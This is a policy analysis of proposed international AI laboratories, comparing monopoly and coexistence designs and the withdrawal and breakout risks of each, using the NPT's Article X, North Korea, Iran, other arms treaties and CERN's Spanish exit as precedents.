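# Leaving an International AI Laboratory: Withdrawal Rights and Breakout Risk under Monopoly and Coexistence

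## Two designs for an international AI laboratory

An international AI laboratory, or joint laboratory, is a proposed institution, owned and overseen by several states, that would train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. None is operating yet. Advocates usually point to earlier shared ventures such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; Airbus, the aircraft maker; or Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments founded in the 1960s. They agree much less about what should happen to existing AI laboratories.

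Under the monopoly design, the joint laboratory would be the only place where anyone may train the most capable models, and members would close their own frontier programs or convert them to other work. Under the coexistence design, the joint laboratory would work beside national ones, with or without a limit on how large those may grow. Advocates mostly argue about safety and money, but the choice also determines what a state still has if the agreement breaks down or another member leaves first.

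### What frontier training needs

Frontier training, the training of models at or near the highest capability of the day, requires compute, which is the calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers count compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Supplying it takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, data centres to house them, and a great deal of electricity. A laboratory also needs data, skilled staff, and the methods those staff have worked out, which companies mostly keep as trade secrets. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

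In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the cost of the leading training run of 2025 at about $0.5 billion and that of the leading computing cluster at about $3 billion. Extending past growth (2.4-fold a year for runs, 1.9-fold for clusters), they project costs of $6.6 billion and $20.6 billion in 2028. They acknowledge that the projection is rough, and cite the head of the AI company Anthropic, who expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion as early as 2026. These training figures are for single runs, but a laboratory that wants to stay at the frontier pays for several in each generation of models, and for failed experiments.

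The case for pooling follows from how these costs change with the number of users. Running a model costs more the more people use it, so each country can pay for its own use. Training costs the same whether ten million people use the model or a billion, so states that share a training run split a cost that few could pay alone. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) rests on the same premise, that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone.

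Building data centres also takes time, even with enough money. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. By late July 2026 the European Commission had raised the number to seven but was only then inviting firms to bid, as McNeil reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The 2027 date now looks optimistic. Electricity can also cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China. Chips alone are not enough, either. Abecassis and colleagues observe that Meta had plenty of compute and data but still seems to have struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers.

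A split between partners affects these inputs differently. Chips, buildings and power lines stay in the country where they are located. Staff can go home, if their contracts and governments let them, and take their knowledge of the methods with them. Weights are a computer file, and only good security keeps a departing member from taking a copy. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) likewise describes algorithms and data as easy to copy, share and steal. This is one reason the proposals' prohibitions on states, described below, focus on compute.

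### The monopoly design

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the purest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* in October 2023. A single, highly secure facility would have sole permission to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can.) They argue that a model may acquire dangerous abilities while it is still in training, so auditing the finished model could be too late. Overseers must therefore watch the training itself and be able to stop it. The authors conclude that this requires one central facility and a ban on unofficial development everywhere else.

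Signatories would therefore outlaw all other training runs above a compute threshold, suggested as 10^24 FLOP, and order cloud-computing companies to block them. They would deny AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out and to signatories that broke the rules. In return, all signatories would share the facility's benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. The facility would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore. Its scientists would sign non-compete clauses barring them from similar projects after they left. On paper, this would prevent a state that withdrew from bringing its experts home to continue the work, but it is hard to see who would enforce the clauses inside that state.

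The policy paper *Taking control* (2023) pairs the same consortium with a global cap on everyone else's compute, on the ground that the consortium can do careful safety research only if nobody is racing it. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly set political feasibility aside. This is a major omission, because the states with the most to give up are the ones whose agreement matters most.

The philosopher William MacAskill starts with feasibility instead. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a January 2026 Forethought note that he describes as work in progress, he proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" and drafts a plain-English treaty for it. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Other states,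 including China, and very large companies could buy in later.

Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", half of it split equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to later members, including companies, which would receive profits but no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the vote and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, whether a non-member is in good standing, how to amend the treaty and how to enforce it.

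Everyone except the United States holds a combined 48%, so no coalition can enforce the treaty against the United States, or amend it, without American consent. The United States and all the other founders together hold 67%, a third of a percentage point above the two-thirds threshold. Because companies' shares carry no votes, the American share of the votes may grow as companies buy in. If companies took the whole 23%, and those shares dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, enough to meet the threshold alone. The only remaining check on a major decision would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree.

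In his summary, MacAskill has members ban all frontier training outside the project. His treaty text is less strict. It allows a member to train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and overseers can verify that the model will not learn to automate much of AI research. This threshold is a thousand times the one Hausenloy and colleagues chose a little over two years earlier, which suggests how quickly a number in a treaty can become outdated. The project may change the threshold as the technology changes.

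Besides the ban, MacAskill wants the project to hire one or more AI companies and fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it also leads by size. He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The trend that Abecassis and colleagues use, if extended to 2030, gives about $38 billion. Both figures are guesses, but the gap matters because a rich state that had left might find $38 billion in an emergency, while almost no state could find $1 trillion.

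A non-member is in good standing if it has made no unapproved training run above the threshold and has not attacked members. It receives a share of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members also get a vote, a return on their investment and the right to buy frontier chips. A state that falls out of good standing loses all AI-related trade. The draft has no withdrawal article, but these rules imply what a state would lose by leaving. A state that left and trained nothing large would keep its access to the models but lose its vote and its chip supply. A state that left in order to train a large model would lose the remaining benefits too.

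MacAskill finds a monopoly attractive because a developer without rivals can slow down or pause for some months at a dangerous moment, and can more easily keep the weights secure. His main worries are bureaucracy and the concentration of power. Emery‑Xu and colleagues, who compare a monopoly with other ways to govern military technology, think it needs less intrusive monitoring than a system of verified limits but may reduce national sovereignty. A member might barely notice that loss of sovereignty until it wanted to leave.

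### The coexistence design

Abecassis and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote their November 2025 blueprint for what they call bridge powers, countries that are strong in research, data and computing but too small to sustain frontier AI alone. The United States and China are not among them. In the blueprint, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosts, they argue for a third source of frontier models.

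Its authors see two bad options for such countries. They can adopt American or Chinese systems, and then a foreign government or company can read their data, worsen the service or cut it off. Or they can hold back from adopting them and fall behind economically and militarily. A partnership would let them pool computing and the cost of preparing data, and would give researchers who have moved abroad a reason to return. The authors count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes people who were born elsewhere but have spent their careers in California.

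The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, and would spread its other computing among the members. Members would contribute money, chips, data or people and receive licences to the resulting models, possibly in proportion to their contributions.

The blueprint does not oblige members to close national laboratories or stay below a limit. It does anticipate that, with a shared frontier model available, members' companies could concentrate on what it calls downstream work: adapting the model, building products on it and specialising it for an industry. It compares this to the way public utilities free private firms from building their own. This division of labour is sensible while the partnership lasts, but a country whose companies have all moved downstream may after some years have no team able to train a frontier model.

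The blueprint has no terms for leaving. It leaves the form of the partnership to the founding members and mentions only "flexible participation models", from founder to research partner. It does say that the investment is not all-or-nothing, because the data centres would still serve national purposes if progress in AI stalled, and trained people and good datasets are worth having in any case. This argument concerns failure of the technology or failure to reach the frontier, but the same assets would also remain if the partners fell out, for whichever countries they were in.

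The blueprint's partnership also coexists with outsiders. American and Chinese companies would go on selling models whatever the bridge powers did, so a state that left could buy from them or use models with published weights. The blueprint estimates that these open models lag by anywhere from three months to more than six, and it warns that security agencies may one day stop their release. Even so, a departing state would have a fallback that a worldwide monopoly would remove.

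### Cases between the two

The two designs are the ends of a range. Variants along it differ in how much frontier training a member may do in its own territory.

| Variant | What a member may train at home | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Full monopoly | Nothing above a low compute threshold | Main proposal of Hausenloy and colleagues |
| Monopoly with licences | Large runs that the joint laboratory approves and oversees | MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought |
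| Capped national laboratories | Large runs under national oversight, up to a fixed ceiling | Two-threshold variant in Hausenloy and colleagues |
| Uncapped national laboratories | Whatever it can afford | Blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues |

The consortium paper describes the two-threshold variant only in a footnote. Runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold" would face audits and close monitoring by the national government, and runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. This could amount to monopoly or coexistence, depending on how far the Horizon Threshold is below the joint laboratory's own runs. If it is just below them, members keep teams and data centres that could reach the frontier soon after a collapse, but if it is a thousand times lower, they keep very little of use.

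The effect of a fixed compute cap also changes over time. If the joint laboratory's training runs grow while the cap stays the same, national laboratories fall further behind each year, and an agreement that began as coexistence becomes a monopoly without anyone amending it. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a laboratory do more with the same compute. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the cap over time to offset this.

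Licences are less predictable than caps because they depend on somebody granting them. Approval of outside training runs is not on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so a simple majority would decide it by default, and the United States has one. It could license American laboratories and refuse all others. The arrangement could then work much like coexistence for the United States but like a monopoly for Germany or Japan.

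### How far governments have gone

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The same month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). When the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping wanted AI kept under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that both men wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed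 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No government has publicly proposed a treaty for a joint laboratory, with or without a monopoly.

The nearest thing to a joint laboratory is EFAI, the European Future AI Lab, whose launch the French presidency announced on 2 December 2026 in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Seven countries back the planned non-profit, which combines public computing time with private pledges of €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. That funding would pay for roughly one leading training run at 2026 prices, based on the projection of Abecassis and colleagues. EFAI belongs at the coexistence end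 of the range, if only because seven European states have no way to close anyone else's laboratory.

### Leaving in law, leaving in practice and cheating

A state leaves in law when it announces its withdrawal under the treaty and any notice period ends. Until then, it must meet its obligations. A state leaves in practice when it stops behaving as a member by withholding its money, recalling its staff, or restarting frontier training at home. It may do so long before its notice expires, or without giving notice. A state that secretly trains a forbidden model while keeping its seat and its share of the benefits is cheating, but it has not left in either sense.

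In arms control, breakout means a state's rush to acquire a capability that a treaty forbids, whether openly or in secret. The term fits a monopoly well, because any large training run outside the joint laboratory is a breach. It hardly applies when national laboratories are uncapped, because a member breaks no rule by training a frontier model at home. Such a member can still cheat its partners, for instance by passing the shared weights or methods to its own companies.

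The three also give the other members very different amounts of warning. After a formal notice, the other members know the date of withdrawal. If a country recalls its staff, they know that something is wrong. They have no warning of a secret program until they find it, and by then it may have been running for months.

Each design therefore has to specify what physical resources and legal rights a state would have on the day the agreement fails. The resources are chips on its own soil, people who have recently trained a large model, and perhaps a copy of the weights. Even a state with all of these may have no legal right to use them until a treaty releases it.

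## The right to withdraw under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return they may obtain civilian nuclear technology. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament. For a state without weapons, joining the NPT is a little like joining a monopoly, because the state gives up one kind of national program and gets a share of the benefits. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so a state that wants to leave has to use Article X rather than wait for the treaty to expire. Some drafts of AI agreements copy this article.

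Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the UN Security Council, and the notice must include a statement of those events.

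### What each phrase restrains

*The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) traces much of this wording to an earlier agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. George Bunn helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, and Roland Timerbaev for the Soviet Union.

The American and British governments had drafted a list of acceptable reasons for leaving the 1963 treaty, including a violation by another party and a threatening test by a state outside it. Under their draft, a state that wanted to leave could also have called a conference of the parties to assess the situation. The Americans needed some exit to get the treaty through the Senate, where members might want the United States to resume testing if China began. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, thought any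 state could drop obligations that had come to threaten its supreme interests, and he wanted no wording that hinted at China. The negotiators settled on the general formula about extraordinary events and dropped the conference.

The phrase "in exercising its national sovereignty" in Article X reflects Gromyko's view and places no limit on withdrawal. At the NPT's 2005 review conference, the US delegation called withdrawal a "sovereign right", apparently meaning that a state could withdraw for any reason. Bunn and Timerbaev object that American negotiators took a different position in the 1960s.

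The most important phrase in Article X is "if it decides." In *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, Kirgis (2003) argues that it leaves the judgment to the withdrawing state, whether or not its complaints are objectively true. Customary international law arguably requires the state to decide in good faith, but the NPT sets up no body to determine whether it has. Bunn and Timerbaev read the clause more strictly. They recall that Egypt told the other negotiators that withdrawal should not be a matter of absolute discretion, and that many delegations seemed to agree. They also infer from the duty to give reasons that the other parties and the Security Council may judge those reasons. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because other states may find the reasons inadequate, but nothing in Article X voids the withdrawal if they do.

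On paper, the strictest part of the withdrawal clause is the requirement of "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject, which should rule out leaving over a trade quarrel, for example. "Supreme interests" is undefined, although the phrase plainly excludes minor inconvenience. Bunn and Timerbaev rightly call the combination a fairly high standard, but the withdrawing state decides for itself whether it has met that standard.

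Kirgis points out that the three months' notice is worded in the treaty as a promise, not as a condition of a valid exit. A state that leaves on shorter notice breaks its promise, and any state that can show harm could in theory claim reparation, but the withdrawal may still be effective.

The NPT was new in requiring a withdrawing state to notify the Security Council and give its reasons. Brazil's delegate complained during the negotiations that the Council's job was to keep the peace, not to take part in treaty withdrawals. The American delegate answered that the Council ought to discuss situations that could affect peace and security, and the Soviet delegate added that it should hear the reasons from the departing state itself. Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that the Council may delay or prevent a withdrawal that threatens the peace. The UN Charter gives it that power regardless of Article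 X, which only ensures that the Council gets early notice. Any of the five permanent members can veto action, so the Council provides no check on their own withdrawals and an unreliable one on those of their allies.

### The default rules for leaving a treaty

General international law fills the gaps in a treaty's own exit terms. The main source is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. The convention does not apply retroactively to the NPT, but lawyers treat many of its rules as customary law that binds states.

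Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes three of the relevant articles while surveying how states might end an AI treaty. Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state may leave a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. This rule would apply to MacAskill's draft for an AI project, which has no withdrawal article. The omission would make lawful exit harder, whether or not MacAskill intended that.

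Under Article 62, a state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. Finke suggests that an AI treaty might meet this test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. This seems doubtful, because anyone drafting such a treaty would foresee that danger.

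Under Article 70 (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1987), a state no longer has to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect, but rights and obligations that arose earlier remain. A state that began a secret weapons program in its fifth year of membership and left in its sixth would still be responsible for the violation. However, Article 70 sets no penalty and does not require the state to return equipment it acquired lawfully as a member. Diplomats tried to fill these gaps after North Korea left.

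### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. Its state news agency, KCNA (2003), said it did so partly because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying nuclear technology. It should have signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA within 18 months but delayed until January 1992, after the United States had announced the withdrawal of its short-range nuclear weapons and suspended Team Spirit, a yearly military exercise with South Korea.

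IAEA teams made six inspections between May 1992 and February 1993. They concluded that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium, a bomb material, than it had reported, and they asked to inspect two further sites. North Korea refused, describing the sites as military. The IAEA's board backed the inspectors in February 1993. On 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, citing the revival of Team Spirit and accusing the inspectors of not being impartial.

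According to Bunn and Timerbaev, China would not support forcing North Korea to admit the inspectors, so the Security Council could agree only to call on it to do so. North Korea ignored the call and negotiated with the United States instead. On 11 June 1993, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the two governments issued a joint statement. The United States promised not to use or threaten force, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as we deemed necessary", in KCNA's words.

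Article X has no provision for suspending a notice of withdrawal. North Korea took advantage of this by claiming a "unique status", half inside the treaty and half outside. It let inspectors change the tapes and batteries in their monitoring equipment, to show that nobody had diverted the material they already knew about, but refused full inspections. KCNA quotes a senior American diplomat as expressing "understanding" of this status in December 1993. The United States had good reason to accommodate North Korea, since it wanted the talks to continue, but doing so left unclear whether the 1993 notice was void or only suspended.

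In June 1994, North Korea was still refusing inspections and President Bill Clinton was considering military action when former president Jimmy Carter phoned from Pyongyang to report that North Korea's leaders would negotiate. (Bunn and Timerbaev misdate this call to 1993.) The resulting Agreed Framework of October 1994 froze North Korea's plutonium program. In exchange, an American-led consortium would build, by a target date of 2003, two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material. The United States would supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime.

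The reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, and in November it decided to stop the oil shipments. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT, effective the next day, and added that it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons "at this stage". It argued that it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993.

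Bunn and Timerbaev find a flaw in this argument. If North Korea was completing its 1993 notice, it also had to rely on the reasons it gave in 1993. Its newer complaints, that President George W. Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and was planning a pre-emptive strike, would have required a new three-month notice period.

The two negotiators think North Korea's 1993 reasons failed the test anyway. Their argument about the military exercise is persuasive, since it was one of many and came after the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea. I find it less persuasive that the inspectors' alleged bias was unrelated to the treaty's subject. All of Article III is about inspection, so a dispute over inspection seems related, however poor North Korea's case was.

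The argument over dates soon stopped mattering much in practice. A full three months from the new announcement ended on 10 April 2003, and by then China and Russia had blocked an American-led attempt to agree even a Security Council statement, according to the Acronym Institute. Japan maintained that North Korea was still bound by the treaty because it had not followed the withdrawal procedure, according to VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003). According to the research organisation NTI, the general view is that withdrawal took effect on 10 April, although the parties have never jointly declared this. Finke notes that the United States still treats North Korea as violating the treaty, which presupposes that it is a party. Membership counts also differ, with the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* giving 191 parties in 2026 and Finke giving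 190, presumably because of North Korea.

North Korea's inspection agreement was to last only as long as it remained a party to the NPT, as Kirgis explains, so a valid withdrawal would have ended the inspectors' right to return. Whatever its status under the treaty, North Korea kept the reactor, the plutonium plant and the people who ran them.

North Korea exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. In Resolution 1718, the Security Council then demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and imposed sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to issue binding orders. The Council passed further sanctions after a second test in 2009, but the International Peace Institute (2010) still listed the country's status under the NPT as an open issue.

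The nuclear test came three years and nine months after the 2003 announcement, so other states had far more warning than Article X requires. A longer notice period would probably have changed little, because those states could not agree on what to do with the time. The Council acted only after the test, when sanctions could punish North Korea but no longer keep it from getting the bomb.

### Attempts to tighten the clause

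In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General proposed that any notice of withdrawal should trigger immediate verification of whether the state had complied with the treaty, ordered by the Security Council if necessary. Bunn and Timerbaev describe the more detailed ideas that governments brought to the 2005 review conference.

The European Union wanted everything a state had developed for peaceful purposes as a member to stay under inspection and restricted to peaceful use after the state left. The state would also have to stop using equipment and material from abroad, which the IAEA would freeze until they could be dismantled or returned. Japan proposed that suppliers secure in advance the right to take their goods back or have them neutralised. The United States asked for a prompt Security Council meeting after any notice of withdrawal but maintained that withdrawal was a sovereign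 right. Russia supported political measures to make states more responsible about leaving but opposed any revision of the treaty.

A duty to return foreign equipment would have left most of North Korea's weapons program in place. The Soviet Union had supplied a research reactor in the 1960s, but North Korea later mined its own uranium and built its own reactors and plutonium plant. The Soviets had also trained North Korean engineers, and training cannot be returned. The EU's broader rule would have covered the home-built plants too, but it depended on inspectors getting back into a country that had just expelled them. Similarly, members of a joint laboratory could agree to return chips, but they could never be sure that a leaver had deleted every copy of the model weights.

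The 2005 conference ended without any substantive agreement. In September 2009 the Security Council adopted some of the milder ideas in Resolution 1887. The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, including the reasons given, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged exporters to require a right to recover nuclear material and equipment if the buyer ended or broke its inspection agreement. The resolution gives some political support to suppliers who want such terms, but does not oblige any supplier to demand them. It also does not commit the Council to a particular response to a withdrawal, and the permanent members can still veto any action.

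Progress has since depended largely on review conferences, which decide by consensus and have often failed over other matters. The United States blocked an outcome in 2015, and Russia did so in 2022 over its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The 2026 conference broke down over Iran, as Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports.

A formal amendment would be harder still. It needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including every recognised nuclear-weapon state and every party then on the IAEA's board. It takes effect only after the same kind of majority ratifies it, and it binds only the states that ratify. A state considering withdrawal could therefore decline to ratify a stricter exit clause. Like Gromyko, many governments probably also prefer a loose clause because they may want to use it one day.

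### Iran's threats to leave

Iran has not left the NPT, but its politicians have repeatedly threatened to withdraw since Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA after the attacks (Meyer 2025, *The Future of Iran's Nuclear Program*). According to Iran International, members of parliament said a withdrawal bill was ready and could pass within a day. They were also responding to European threats to restore the sanctions lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal.

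Iran's case under Article X is stronger on its face than North Korea's was, because an attack on nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection is extraordinary and directly related to the treaty's subject. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Iran International that other states would not recognise a withdrawal and that the ban on nuclear weapons would still apply. He is probably right about how Western governments would react, but the legal position is less certain because Article X leaves much to the withdrawing state's own judgment.

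The threats became more frequent after Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A month later a member of parliament, Malek Shariati, introduced a bill to leave the NPT and repeal the law that implemented the 2015 deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war in June, but the 60 days set aside to negotiate a final agreement ran out in August. In September Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the decision would depend on American behaviour, as reported in Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). By 1 November he had named a resumption of hostilities as a trigger, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026).

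On 23 November a foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran remained a party to the treaty and had not decided whether to withdraw, while parliament was still considering the question. Sputnik's Chinese-language report, *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026), adds that some members of parliament consider withdrawal entirely feasible and easy.

Iran has stayed in the treaty even though leaving seems easy. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) quotes one explanation from Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee. He said that senior officials had directed that Iran should not leave. In his view, it should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because announcing or even debating withdrawal could bring further harm.

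This reasoning exposes a weakness in the notice period. Three months' notice is meant to give other states time to persuade or restrain a state that wants to leave, but a state that expects to be attacked during those months has a reason to finish its weapons program in secret before giving notice. It would then be cheating before it withdrew, and other states would lose the warning that Article X was supposed to provide. However, the Iran scholar Sina Azodi argued in ExchangeMonitor's *Iran NPT exit could spur regional proliferation, scholar warns* (2026) that an Iranian exit would not necessarily signal an immediate decision to build a bomb. Other governments would have to respond without knowing whether Iran had made that decision.

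### Notice periods in other arms treaties

The NPT's notice period is among the shortest in arms control. The table's entries for START, New START, the nuclear ban treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty come from Finke's survey, and the rest come from the treaties' exit articles. START and New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the two countries' missile defences.

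| Treaty | Notice | Other terms of exit |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | No reason needed; earliest end in December 1936; one notice ends the treaty for everyone |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | Supreme interests; notice also goes to the Security Council |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Supreme interests |
| START (1991) | 6 months | Supreme interests |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | Supreme interests; notice also goes to the Security Council |
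| New START (2010) | 3 months | Supreme interests |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | 12 months | Supreme interests; a state at war remains bound until the war ends |

Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but the treaty requires three. Finke also places Japan's notice under the Washington treaty at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave notice in December 1934 and the treaty ended two years later. Outside arms control, Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which a four-month notice period would be longer than only about 28% of the other notice periods.

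Two of the treaties handle exit differently from the NPT. Under the Washington treaty, which capped the battleship fleets of five naval powers, Japan's notice of withdrawal released the other four as well, and they had two years to plan their own shipbuilding. Under the NPT, when one state leaves, its neighbours remain bound unless they withdraw separately. The nuclear ban treaty has the strictest terms, and its wartime rule would stop a state in Iran's position from leaving until the fighting was over. However, no state with nuclear weapons has joined it, so its terms have never applied to one.

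The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty followed the required procedure. The treaty rested on the idea that neither side would need to keep adding missiles if neither could build an effective shield. President Bush gave Russia notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from developing defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states, and that the Cold War was over. It was debatable whether these reasons amounted to extraordinary events or simply a change of policy. But the treaty had only two parties and required no notice to the Security Council, and Russia had no practical way to contest the decision.

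The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect in June 2002. The treaty had allowed research on missile defence and some testing of land-based interceptors, so the United States already had designs and contractors, and within days it broke ground on missile silos in Alaska. The withdrawal also ended START II, a treaty on further cuts in nuclear weapons, because Russia's parliament had made its approval of START II conditional on the ABM Treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev suggest that the more modest Moscow Treaty of 2002 was probably part of what the United States gave Russia in return for the withdrawal.

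In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, alleging American non-compliance. Because it did not use the treaty's exit clause, it gave no three months' notice and did not have to claim that its supreme interests were in danger. Inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with Russia still formally a party.

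## How states leave jointly owned laboratories and enterprises

The NPT is a set of promises, so a state that leaves it has no common property to divide. A joint laboratory would own buildings, chips and trained models, owe money and employ staff. Governments have had to settle such matters at CERN, Intelsat, ITER and Euratom. ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, inspects civil nuclear material in its member states and organises nuclear supply and research.

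The terms below come from CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971; the ITER agreement, which follows the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application* (2006); and Intelsat's 1971 agreements, which the Government of Malta has published. Euratom uses the European Union's exit clause, Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union.

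| Body | Earliest notice | When the exit takes effect | The leaver's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | After the convention's first 7 years | End of the financial year after the year of notice | No refund |
| ITER | After the agreement's first 10 years; never for the host party | End of the financial year after the year of notice | Still owes its construction share, and a decommissioning share if it leaves during operation |
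| Intelsat | Any time | 3 months after notice | Receives the value of its investment, less its share of existing commitments |
| Euratom | Any time | 2 years after notice, unless the parties agree otherwise | Settled by negotiation |

Unlike Article X of the NPT, none of these clauses requires a state to cite extraordinary events or give any other reason for leaving. CERN and ITER in effect require between one and two years' notice, depending on when in the year the state gives it.

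### CERN and the Spanish exit

CERN fits the coexistence model. Its convention directs it to cooperate with national laboratories and avoid duplicating their work. It does no military research and must publish its results, so a former member can still read them.

A state that leaves loses its vote and its claim on the property. If CERN dissolved, any surplus would go to the states that were members at the time, in proportion to what they had paid. A state that had contributed for decades and left the year before would receive nothing, although it would also avoid sharing any deficit. The council may set a minimum period of participation in a programme and cap spending during that period. This stops a country from voting for an expensive machine and then leaving its partners to pay for it.

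Spain joined CERN in 1962 and soon had trouble paying its contributions. According to CERN's *Spain quits*, the organisation cut them by 50% for 1964, 35% for 1965 and 20% for 1966. Spain asked for a further 35% reduction from 1967 onwards, but the finance committee refused. Spain gave notice of withdrawal, then asked the council in 1968 to suspend the notice while it looked for a way to stay. In June 1969 it wrote that it had found none and that its withdrawal would take effect retroactively from 31 December 1968. CERN's convention, like Article X, has no provision for suspending a notice, but the omission did no harm in this case because nobody feared what Spain might do outside CERN.

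Spain had no accelerator that could replace CERN's. It rejoined CERN in 1983, and CERN's *Spain rejoins* calls the return a renaissance of high-energy physics in the country, though CERN is not a neutral judge. According to CERN Courier, Spain also created a national particle physics programme that year, which paid for work on international experiments and some salaries. The new money must have helped, but the programme was largely a way of using CERN. By 2023 Spain was paying 85.3 million Swiss francs a year, or 7.26% of all members' contributions, and 162 of its nationals were on the staff, according to slides from the physics meeting IMFP2023.

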